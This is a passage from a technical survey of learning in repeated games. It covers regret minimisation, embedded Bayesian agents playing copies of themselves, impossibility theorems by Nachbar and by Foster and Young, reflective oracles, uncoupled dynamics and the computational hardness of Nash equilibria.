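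The optimizer's guarantee weakens when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than the Stackelberg value calculated by assuming that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. No-regret learners may instead settle on a correlated equilibrium that is worse for the optimizer.

### Are two regret minimisers in equilibrium?

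A learning rule that protects a player from exploitation is not necessarily a best response to the opponent's rule. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) study when two no-swap-regret rules are in approximate equilibrium, if each player commits to an algorithm before a long repeated game. A player who abandons such a rule while the opponent keeps theirs can get at most the Stackelberg value, and can get close to it by playing the same mixed strategy every round. If both players keep their rules, each gets their payoff in the correlated equilibrium that play approaches. The two rules are therefore in equilibrium only if that correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values.

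| Game | Payoffs if both minimise swap regret | Stackelberg values | In equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 each | 1 each | Yes |
| Matching pennies | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | Yes |
| Parking | 0 each | 0.5 each | No |
| Two drivers | At most 12 in total | 7 each | No |

The parking game has only one correlated equilibrium, in which all four combinations are equally likely. Either player could do better by committing to a mixture. Each driver would like to commit to going, but they cannot both get 7.

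Brown and colleagues show that the parking game is typical. In almost every game without an equilibrium in definite actions, no two swap-regret rules are in equilibrium. "Almost every" means that a small random change to the payoffs removes any exception with probability one. In general, a correlated equilibrium can give both players their Stackelberg values only if it is the best commitment outcome for each of them. The follower uses a definite action in such an outcome, and each player is the follower when the other commits, so both must use definite actions. Each action must also be a best response to the other, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium in definite actions. Matching pennies is an exception because it is a constant-sum game, where committing to a strategy gives no advantage. Constant-sum games are rare among all possible payoffs.

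Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule is in equilibrium in these games because it responds to a deviation by lowering the deviator's payoff. A swap-regret learner keeps looking for their own best response, so it is worthwhile to commit to a strategy against them. For example, a warden who patrols 49% of the time can expect a swap-regret learner to keep offending, but can expect retaliation from a player using the punishing rule.

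The player who deviates must also know the other's payoffs or find them out. Brown and colleagues show that finding them out can be much easier against a swap-regret learner. In one family of games, an optimizer can find the best commitment against such a learner in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but needs exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner. The mean-based learner responds to the whole past record, so to see how it responds to a new action, the optimizer must repeat that action until it dominates the record. Each test therefore takes several times as long as everything before it.

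According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, rules with low swap regret are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule does at least as well against every opponent and substantially better against some. A player who knows nothing about the opponent's rule therefore has some reason to use one, though a player who knew the opponent was also using one might prefer to switch.

### Players who predict themselves

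All of these approaches assume that when one player considers a different choice, the other player's rule stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, drops this assumption. Kalai and Lehrer's players have beliefs about their opponents and treat their own plans as separate, whereas Meulemans's players have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes how everyone behaves, including the player. Players update these beliefs after their own actions as well as after seeing the others' actions. If a player believes that the opponent may think in the same way, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too.

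To choose an action, the player computes the expected payoff given that they take it, with the others' moves predicted from the updated beliefs. A strategy that maximises this payoff after every history is an embedded best response. In a repeated game with observed actions, players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if

(a) each player's strategy is an embedded best response given that player's beliefs, and

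(b) each player's forecast of the course of play, including their own actions, gives every event a probability within ε of the true one.

In the exact version, the forecasts are correct. The player then gives some actions probability zero, so the definition takes beliefs about those actions to be the limit of beliefs that give every action a small positive probability.

An embedded equilibrium replaces private beliefs about unused actions with a distribution, known to all players, over the ways their strategies might be related. Each player must best respond to the others' actual behaviour along the path of play and to this distribution elsewhere. If the distribution holds the others' strategies fixed, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If it describes two copies of one program, a player who considers defecting must expect the copy to defect too.

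Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose that every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe and gives positive probability to every finite history, and that all players use embedded best responses. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' continuing strategies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If all players have the same prior, their play also comes close to play in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

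### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two copies of one agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents do not know that they are copies. Each assigns probability α to facing an identical agent and 1 − α to facing an independently drawn one.

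With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the probability c of facing a copy is above one half. Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting against a copy (2 rather than 1) and 1 less against an independent opponent, whatever that opponent does. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1.

Because the two agents are identical and do not randomise, they always make the same move, and every match is evidence that they are copies. If m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have made all the moves so far, Bayes' rule gives

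c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first few rounds of mutual defection. Then c rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64, so the agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on. If the prior gives more than 1/9 to strategies that would always defect, m never falls far enough for the agents to cooperate, and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so which one occurs depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives it more weight.

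Players who care only about the current round could never cooperate in a Nash equilibrium, because they are not deterred by the threat of future punishment that sustains cooperation between Kalai and Lehrer's patient players.

The main objection comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. The agents move at the same time, so neither can influence the other's move. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A causal decision theorist can agree that the copies will very probably make the same move and still say that each should defect. The embedded agents instead follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it.

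Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning. It makes cooperation possible where causal reasoning rules it out, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, because the first is only that the result is desirable and the second is only a fact about how such models work. A stronger reply is that agents are often related, through shared training or because they have found similar solutions to similar problems. An agent that imagined changing its own strategy while its copy's stayed fixed would then be imagining a situation that cannot arise. The causal theorist can respond that this only limits which pairs of choices are possible and does not give either agent any influence over the other.

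Experience cannot settle the dispute. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that reasons causally but wrongly suspects that its environment copies its moves. If its suspicion is strong enough, it also learns to cooperate with an agent like itself, and nothing it observes contradicts the suspicion. In more general settings, where players may have to learn their own payoffs or see only part of what others do, any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because a player may be convinced that every untried action leads to disaster.

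## Can a player's beliefs allow for what the others will really do?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is useful only if players' priors can meet its condition. Their example, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, meets it unusually easily, because the best response to any prior over the strategies g_t is itself some g_t. This no longer holds if the players also think tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move) is possible. A player's best response may then be to defect once, see how the opponent reacts and go back to cooperating, which no g_t does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents they think possible, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

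### How much absolute continuity assumes

When there are finitely many possibilities, a player can meet the condition by giving each some probability, so the condition excludes only dogmatic beliefs. But a repeated game has uncountably many strategies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, argue that a player with a grain of truth must therefore know a great deal before the first round. Even a prior that looks open-minded rules out most of what could happen. For example, a player who thinks every infinite sequence of heads and tails is equally likely is certain that half the tosses will be heads in the long run.

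Miller and Sanchirico also give a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, based on bets. Suppose one observer is sure that a coin lands heads half the time, and another is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. If the first pays the second 9 after each head and receives 11 after each tail, both expect to win 1 per toss. Over an infinite run, each is certain of winning 1 per toss on average, which the other thinks impossible. Any disagreement that keeps recurring at or above some fixed size allows a similar series of bets, and so violates absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that, without an independent reason to expect absolute continuity, assuming it is much the same as assuming that forecasts converge.

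Absolute continuity is also stronger than learning requires. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gives an example, retold here with two friends who choose between an east and a west café. Each gets 2 if they meet at the east café, 1 if they meet at the west café, and 0 if they miss each other. Each believes that the other goes east with some fixed probability, and thinks all values of that probability are equally likely. Going east is best if the other does so with probability above 1/3. Each friend's first forecast of that probability is 1/2, so both go east. Their next forecasts are 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so they keep meeting there forever.

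At the start, each friend gave probability 1/(n + 1) to the other going east in all of the first n rounds, and therefore probability zero to the other going east forever, which is what happens. Absolute continuity fails completely, yet the friends follow an equilibrium path from the first round. After 100 rounds, each gives probability 0.91 to the other going east in all of the next ten. Only their forecasts of the infinite future stay wrong. Under an assumption about players' behaviour, Sandroni proves that beliefs and play come to resemble a Nash equilibrium over any fixed number of future rounds exactly when slightly modified beliefs would satisfy absolute continuity. The modified beliefs must give nearly the same forecasts almost always, and the players' strategies must be nearly optimal under them. This condition is weaker than absolute continuity, but it still concerns how beliefs relate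 to actual play, and players cannot check it in advance.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

The friends learn to predict each other even though each wrongly thinks the other chooses at random. In matching pennies, the same mistake prevents learning. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses a coin with an unknown bias. As they count heads and tails, both players' forecasts of the probability of heads approach one half, but in almost every round each player chooses one side with certainty. The forecasts therefore stay wrong by about one half forever.

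Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is common. In many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs choose strategies that their opponents were certain they would not choose. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, sharpened the result. For each player, take a set of strategies, which we can think of as the ones that the opponent considers possible. In a large class of games, no beliefs allow these sets to satisfy four conditions together:

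1. Learnability: if both players use strategies from their sets, both learn to forecast the next round accurately, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
2. Caution and symmetry: if one player's set contains a strategy that never randomises, the other's set contains every relabelled version of it, such as "do the same" or "do the opposite".
3. Purity: for every strategy in a set, the set also contains one that never randomises and always picks an action that the original uses with at least some fixed probability.
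4. Consistency: each player's set contains a strategy that is a best response, or as close to one as we like, to that player's belief.

Any three of the conditions can hold without the fourth.

| Strategies that the players consider | Learnability | Caution and symmetry | Purity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies: a coin of any fixed bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matching pennies: every strategy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
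| Cafés: only "always go east" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching pennies: only a fair coin in every round | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows are Nash equilibria in which the players start with correct beliefs, so they have nothing to learn. In the last row, the caution and symmetry condition holds trivially because the sets contain no pure strategies.

Take any strategy in the Matcher's set that never randomises. By caution and symmetry, the Mismatcher's set contains what Nachbar calls an evil twin, a strategy that always shows the opposite face to the Matcher's strategy, so the Matcher loses every round. By learnability, the Matcher comes to forecast the twin's moves and so expects to win almost nothing. But whatever the Matcher believes about the next round, those beliefs give one of the two faces at least a one-half probability of winning. The Matcher's strategy therefore cannot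 be a best response to those beliefs.

Randomising does not help the Matcher. If a randomising strategy were a best response, every definite strategy contained in it would be one too. By purity, the set includes one of these definite strategies, which the evil twin has already ruled out. The argument also covers players who only nearly optimise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always wins gets a total of 10. If a randomising strategy comes within ε of the best response at every point, the definite strategy that always picks its more likely face comes within about 20ε. Against the evil twin, that definite strategy falls short of the best response by about 5, so the theorem still applies to a Matcher who tolerates any loss below about 0.25.

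The theorem holds at any level of patience if the least a player can get by best responding is more than the most that player can guarantee with one definite action. These payoffs are 1/2 and 0 in matching pennies, and also for friends who like two cafés equally. If the two payoffs are equal but neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, as with the two drivers at the bridge, for whom both payoffs are 2, Nachbar proves the result only for impatient players. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better in a single round, so the theorem does not apply.

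In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement. In the café game, a friend's evil twin goes to whichever café the friend avoids, and so never meets anyone either. A player who expects others to optimise therefore does not need to learn to predict the twin's behaviour. Norman requires only that players learn to predict the play that near-optimal strategies generate, and proves that this is enough for approximate convergence to Nash equilibrium. This weaker requirement is compatible with diverse beliefs in many coordination games, where players want to be predictable. But in matching pennies, where each player wants to outguess the other, the Mismatcher's evil twin wins every round, so the twin's behaviour is optimal and Norman's version of the impossibility remains for impatient players.

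### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies a player should consider. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, avoid that question by proving a result for all priors and all ways of forecasting from past play. They modify matching pennies by adding a small random amount to every payoff before the first round. The payoffs then stay fixed for the rest of the game, and each player sees only their own.

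Suppose the Matcher gets 1.004 for matching on Heads, 0.996 for matching on Tails and 0 for not matching. A Matcher who cares only about the current round is indifferent if they forecast that the Mismatcher will play Heads with probability exactly 0.498, and otherwise has one best action. The forecast depends only on the history, because the Matcher learns nothing about the Mismatcher from their own payoffs. There are about a million possible histories after ten rounds, so a forecasting rule can produce at most that many different forecasts at that point, and at most countably many over the whole game. The payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts makes the Matcher indifferent is zero.

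Rational players therefore never randomise. When two such players play matching pennies, each round has a loser, so in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might settle into predictable patterns and because their indifference depends on the whole future. Foster and Young suppose that both players forecast well over a long stretch of rounds. Either player can get about half by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, so neither can expect much more than half. If one player became predictable, the other could win that round, toss a coin from then on and do better than about half. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, so each must be indifferent between showing Heads throughout and showing Tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, the difference in expected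 payoff between the two always rises with the payoffs from Heads, so it is zero for at most one value of those payoffs. The payoffs are drawn at random, so they take that value with probability zero.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for all payoffs outside a set of probability zero, it is thus certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other's play and that play does not come close to Nash equilibrium. This holds for every discount factor below one, and the proof extends to every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players use all their actions in every equilibrium.

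As *Belief Learning* points out, the theorem needs players who optimise exactly, whereas Nachbar's does not. It does not cover a Matcher who tosses a coin whenever Heads and Tails seem almost equally good, though such a player would lose very little. Even where the theorem applies, the frequencies of Heads and Tails can still approach one half, so overall play can look like equilibrium to an outside observer. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly argues that when players do not know one another's payoffs, theorists should look for Nash equilibrium in beliefs, not in the true strategies. This agrees with Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies and with Jordan's result. It is a good defence, but it gives up Kalai and Lehrer's stronger conclusion about what players actually do.

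### Reflective oracles

A player might naturally consider every strategy that a computer program can carry out. This set is countable, so a prior can give each strategy some probability, but a best response to such a prior is not computable. If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this regress in 2015 using a hypothetical device they call a reflective oracle, which programs can consult about programs. The oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. That program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way or at random.

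The last rule prevents contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is when the oracle is allowed to toss a coin.

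A player can use the oracle to find a best response. Scale the expected payoffs of two actions to lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (payoff of the first action − payoff of the second).

This probability is above one half exactly when the first action is better, so the player asks the oracle whether it is above one half and follows the answer. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and the player's choice is then random too. This is how mixed play arises among Bayesian players who have no reason of their own to randomise.

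Wyeth and colleagues consider all strategies that programs with access to one such oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy and a strategy ζ that serves as a prior over the whole class. For each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. The best responses to ζ are also in the class, so if every player expects the others to play according to ζ, every player's prior satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

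This leads to two convergence theorems. The first covers players who repeat a known game with computable payoffs, see one another's actions and best respond to ζ. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for every ε > 0 their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The other theorem, from Leike and colleagues, covers players who do not know the game either. Ordinary Bayesian players may explore too little to learn it, so these players use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, does what would be best if it were true, and later draws again. In every computable game, for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response to the others approaches one.

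These theorems are compatible with both impossibility results. The oracle class satisfies learnability and consistency. It also satisfies caution and symmetry, because a program can easily relabel another program's output. It does not satisfy purity, because a strategy that randomises only at exact ties is in the class, but a version that always breaks those ties deterministically may not be.

Foster and Young assume that chance draws payoffs from a continuous range. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so the probability of drawing one is zero, and their theorem allows exceptions with probability zero. These exceptions still matter in practice, because a player who rounds their payoffs to ten decimal places has computable payoffs and loses almost nothing by it. For practical purposes, then, the construction avoids Foster and Young's result by replacing exact optimisation with something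 very close to it.

### What the oracle costs

All the players must consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they treat ties and programs that never stop, and a strategy that uses one oracle may fall outside the class of strategies that use another. Wyeth and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that Nash equilibria arise naturally in their setting if it is natural to give players a common oracle. The players do not have to agree on strategies, but sharing an oracle already makes their beliefs fit together. Miller and Sanchirico's objection to how much the players must share at the start therefore still partly applies.

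No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that approaches each correct answer, but without ever showing how close the guesses are. Their program tries answers to the first k queries in multiples of 1/2^k, runs each program involved for at most k steps and rejects answers that lead to contradictions. It then extends the remaining answers to k + 1 queries, and so on.

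Neither theorem bounds how long convergence takes. As with any beliefs that contain a grain of truth, bad surprises can come at any time, and here the computations between them may also be enormous. The result shows that a rich and consistent set of beliefs can exist, but not how people or ordinary programs could hold one.

### Replacing beliefs that fail

A player can also stop being strictly Bayesian. In Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2003 model, players usually trust one hypothesis about their opponents, test it against what they see, and pick a new one when it fails. Suppose the Matcher assumes that the Mismatcher shows Heads 70% of the time, and then sees 520 Heads in 1,000 rounds. That is more than twelve standard deviations below the expected 700, so the Matcher drops the hypothesis and draws another at random. A Bayesian whose prior excluded the true hypothesis could never switch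 to it.

If both players' hypotheses are nearly right and both nearly best respond, they are close to an equilibrium. So when they are away from equilibrium, at least one hypothesis must be wrong, and a long enough test will usually reject it. Near equilibrium, the hypotheses pass almost every test, so the players keep them for a long time. But the players have to find these hypotheses by luck. If each new hypothesis has a one in ten chance of being close enough, two players who draw at the same time will both succeed once in a hundred attempts on average, and six players once in a million.

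*Almost-Rational Learning of Nash Equilibrium without Absolute Continuity* considers Bayesian players whose priors have no grain of truth, but who revise badly performing beliefs with some probability, which can be as small as we like. Their play converges in probability to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so at a late enough date they are very likely to be near equilibrium, though they may still leave it occasionally.

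### Populations whose members die

In matching pennies, believing that your opponent tosses a coin of fixed bias is a mistake if you always face the same person, who is also learning, but it can be correct if you face a stream of strangers. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studies large populations, one for each role in a game. In each round, a randomly chosen member of each population plays. Every player then survives with probability γ, and a newcomer with no experience replaces each one who dies. With γ = 0.99, players have lived through 99 rounds on average.

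As in Fudenberg and Levine's model of players with finite lifetimes, a steady state always exists. A player in a steady state sees a series of independent draws from one fixed distribution. Any Bayesian whose prior covers all such distributions learns to predict it, and as lifetimes grow, the steady states become Nash equilibria of the one-round game. Players only need to predict the population's average behaviour, so none has to be more sophisticated than the others. The post leaves open whether populations that start outside a steady state reach one. It also offers little on cases where two firms or two governments deal with each other for decades.

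The post focuses mainly on infra-Bayesian players, whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can predict some things and leave others open. For instance, a player might believe that an opponent never cooperates after a defection and have no view on what else the opponent does. Such a hypothesis can be true without describing the opponent completely, which makes it easier for the player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth. The post conjectures, but does not prove, that these players will do better in repeated games than ordinary Bayesians.

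### What would settle the question

These theorems can all be true together, so a better proof of any one of them would not end the disagreement. A decisive positive result would describe a set of strategies that ordinary programs can run in a reasonable time, and show that the set contains nearly best responses to beliefs about those strategies. It would also have to cover games like matching pennies, bound how long learning takes, and let players start without a shared device. *Belief Learning* lists as open the related question of whether Bayesian models can meet conditions weaker than Nachbar's but still strong enough to be interesting. A proof that no players with limited computing power can meet such conditions, even if they only nearly optimise, would be a decisive negative result.

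Observation could also help, because the theories make different predictions about individual players. In matching pennies, players who meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition come to expect Heads about half the time, and they randomise. Foster and Young's exact optimisers may make the same forecasts, but anyone who knew a player's payoffs and forecasting rule could predict that player's next move.

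## Can any learning process be guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium?

The players who count heads and tails in matching pennies are using fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown proposed around 1950. In every round, each player best responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium whenever one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which they do not, even though every finite game has an equilibrium.

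### Shapley's cycle

In a simple version of Shapley's game, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player gets 1 if the numbers match. The column player gets 1 if their number is the next one after the row player's, where 1 comes after 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3, and each gets 1/3 on average.

Under fictitious play, the row player picks the number that the column player has used most, and the column player picks the number after the one that the row player has used most. Suppose both start with 1 and keep their current number when another is equally good.

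| Rounds | Row player | Column player | Winner | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | Column | 2 |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | Row | 4 |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | Column | 7 |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | Row | 12 |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | Column | 19 |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | Row | 29 |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | Column | 44 |

Play cycles through the same six combinations forever. Each run lasts longer than the one before because a new number has to overcome an older one's lead, and the ratio between successive runs approaches 1.47. The latest run therefore always makes up about a third of all play so far, so the frequencies never settle. The share of rounds in which the row player has used any given number eventually swings between about 13% and 59%. Somebody wins every round, so the players' average payoffs add up to 1, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

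### Stable and unstable equilibria

An equilibrium is a fixed point, so players who start exactly there have no reason to move. This doesn't ensure that players who start elsewhere will reach it. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable under a learning process if players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

Strict equilibria, in which each player's action is the only best response, usually pass this test. At the one-lane bridge, it is a strict equilibrium for the row driver to go and the column driver to wait. If the row driver goes only 95% of the time, the column driver still expects a payoff of 2.2 from waiting and 0.35 from going. A small error does not change either driver's best response, so Hedge and similar rules lead back to the equilibrium.

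In the mixed equilibrium of the same game, each driver waits with probability 2/3. If the column driver waits 70% of the time instead, the row driver expects 4.9 from going and 4.8 from waiting, and so goes more often. This gives the column driver more reason to wait, and the two move toward the strict equilibrium in which the row driver goes and the column driver waits.

Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium to drift to. Let x and y be the probabilities that the Matcher and the Mismatcher show Heads. With a very small learning rate, Hedge changes them at rates proportional to

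x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) then stays constant, because its proportional rate of change is (1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0. The product equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere circle the equilibrium without reaching it. With a larger learning rate, each step lands slightly outside the circle and the players spiral outwards. Their average strategies still approach the equilibrium, as for all regret minimisers in such games.

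*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that this kind of instability is general. Hedge belongs to a large family of regret-minimising rules, and in effectively every game, no equilibrium in which some player randomises is asymptotically stable under any of them.

### Learners who cannot see each other's payoffs

Fictitious play and Hedge are not guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium, and *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that the same is true of a very wide class of learning processes, called uncoupled. In an uncoupled process, the change in each player's strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and Hedge are both uncoupled. Players who all knew the equilibrium could move straight towards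 it, but that process is not uncoupled, because the position of the equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs.

The proof uses a game, based on one by James Jordan, with three players in a circle. Each chooses A or B and wants to differ from the next player. A player who matches the next player gets 0. If player i differs, they get 1 for choosing B and aᵢ, a number close to 1, for choosing A. The three players cannot all differ from their neighbours, and the only equilibrium is mixed.

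If player 2 chooses A with probability x₂, player 1 expects a₁(1 − x₂) from A and x₂ from B. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires

x₂ = a₁/(1 + a₁).

Player 2's equilibrium strategy thus depends on player 1's payoffs, which player 2's learning rule cannot use. The argument now runs as follows.

1. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1, everyone chooses A with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.
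2. If a₁ rises to 1.1, player 2's equilibrium probability becomes 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, and the other two stay at 1/2. A process that converges in the new game must leave player 2 at rest at this point.
3. Player 2's own payoffs are the same in both games, so player 2's rule must do the same thing at the same strategies. In the original game, player 2 therefore also stays at 0.524 when the others are at 1/2.
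4. This holds for every value of a₁ near 1, so in the original game a player 2 who strays slightly from 1/2 feels no pull back. The same is true of players 1 and 3.

To first order, the volume of a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three players' responses to their own displacements. All three responses are zero, so the cloud does not shrink, and play cannot approach the equilibrium from every point in it. Formally, this sum is the trace of the process's Jacobian matrix, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Stability in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

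The theorem does not assume that the players try to increase their payoffs. Shapley's result and others like it concern players who adjust in roughly sensible directions, so the failure to reach equilibrium might have come from the particular kind of adjustment. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the missing information is enough to cause the failure, even if the players know that a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all within a tiny distance of 1.

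Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's strategies must be in a Nash equilibrium. Uncoupled players have exactly this information, yet it does not guarantee that they will reach one by learning. Hart and Mas-Colell also note that uncoupled players can reach correlated equilibrium. They suggest, partly in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law" that some coordination must appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning process.

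### What memory and randomness restore

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic processes that depend only on current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats their action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise, they choose at random. Once an equilibrium has been played twice in a row, everyone keeps playing it. If the repeated actions are not an equilibrium, at least one player was not best responding and chooses at random, so the search continues.

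This is close to blind search, and it takes a long time in large games. Suppose n players have k actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. Random choices produce it with probability 1/kⁿ in each round, and they must do so twice in a row, which takes roughly k²ⁿ rounds. With two actions each, two players need fewer than about 20 rounds, ten need about a million, and twenty need about a trillion.

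*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reviews what else learning processes can achieve. Remembering only one round is not enough in general, but in games with only mixed equilibria, random experimentation with a finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium. Players don't need to see their opponents' actions. In regret testing, for example, a player keeps one mixed strategy for a long time, occasionally tries alternatives, and draws a new strategy at random if an alternative does clearly better. Like the players who test hypotheses about their opponents, these learners are usually near an equilibrium but never stay there permanently.

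Yakov Babichenko showed in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) that players who see only their own actions and payoffs can achieve less than Hart and Mas-Colell's players. No learning rule for such players leads to a pure equilibrium in almost every game that has one, although some rules lead to approximate equilibria.

Better learning rules cannot greatly shorten the time needed to reach equilibrium. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein for players who have two actions each and know only their own payoffs. For some fixed ε, the number of bits these players must exchange grows exponentially with the number of players, even if a share ε of them may still be able to gain more than ε by deviating. Each round of play reveals only one action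 per player, so the number of rounds must also grow exponentially. By contrast, the fastest regret minimisers reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only like the square root of the number of players.

### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even for a computer that knows all the payoffs. Finding one to high precision is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, including when there are only two players. Each problem in this class must have a solution because a path through an enormous network has to end somewhere. Following the path would find the solution, but the path may be exponentially long. Most computer scientists think no algorithm solves all PPAD problems in polynomial time.

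An approximate equilibrium is easier to find than an exact one. In a two-player game with n actions each, some ε-Nash equilibrium has each player mixing evenly over a list of actions whose length is proportional to (log n)/ε². An algorithm can try every such list in about n^(log n) steps for a fixed ε, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that this method is essentially the best possible if two conjectures hold. OpenAI published a proof of one, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, in a 2026 preprint. The other, PPAD-ETH, is that following the paths that define the class PPAD to their ends takes nearly exponential time. In other recent preprints, OpenAI and Claude, Anthropic's model, present refutations of the better-known exponential time hypothesis, based on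 faster algorithms for logical satisfiability problems. Deng, Li and colleagues point out that the savings are small enough that PPAD-ETH already allows for them.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm for two players guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 0.31, and the best for three players guarantees 0.5. Deng, Li and colleagues prove that, if PPAD-ETH holds, the guarantee must get worse as players are added. For any ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ε-Nash equilibrium. In the games they construct, average payoffs are always close to zero, and each player could get nearly 1 by deviating unless the players' strategies encode a solution to a smaller hard game.

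These results also limit what learning can achieve. If some process with easily computed rounds reached an approximate equilibrium of every game after a polynomial number of rounds, a computer could find one quickly by simulating the players. This applies even if the players tell one another all their payoffs. It leaves open whether a process might reach an approximate equilibrium slowly.

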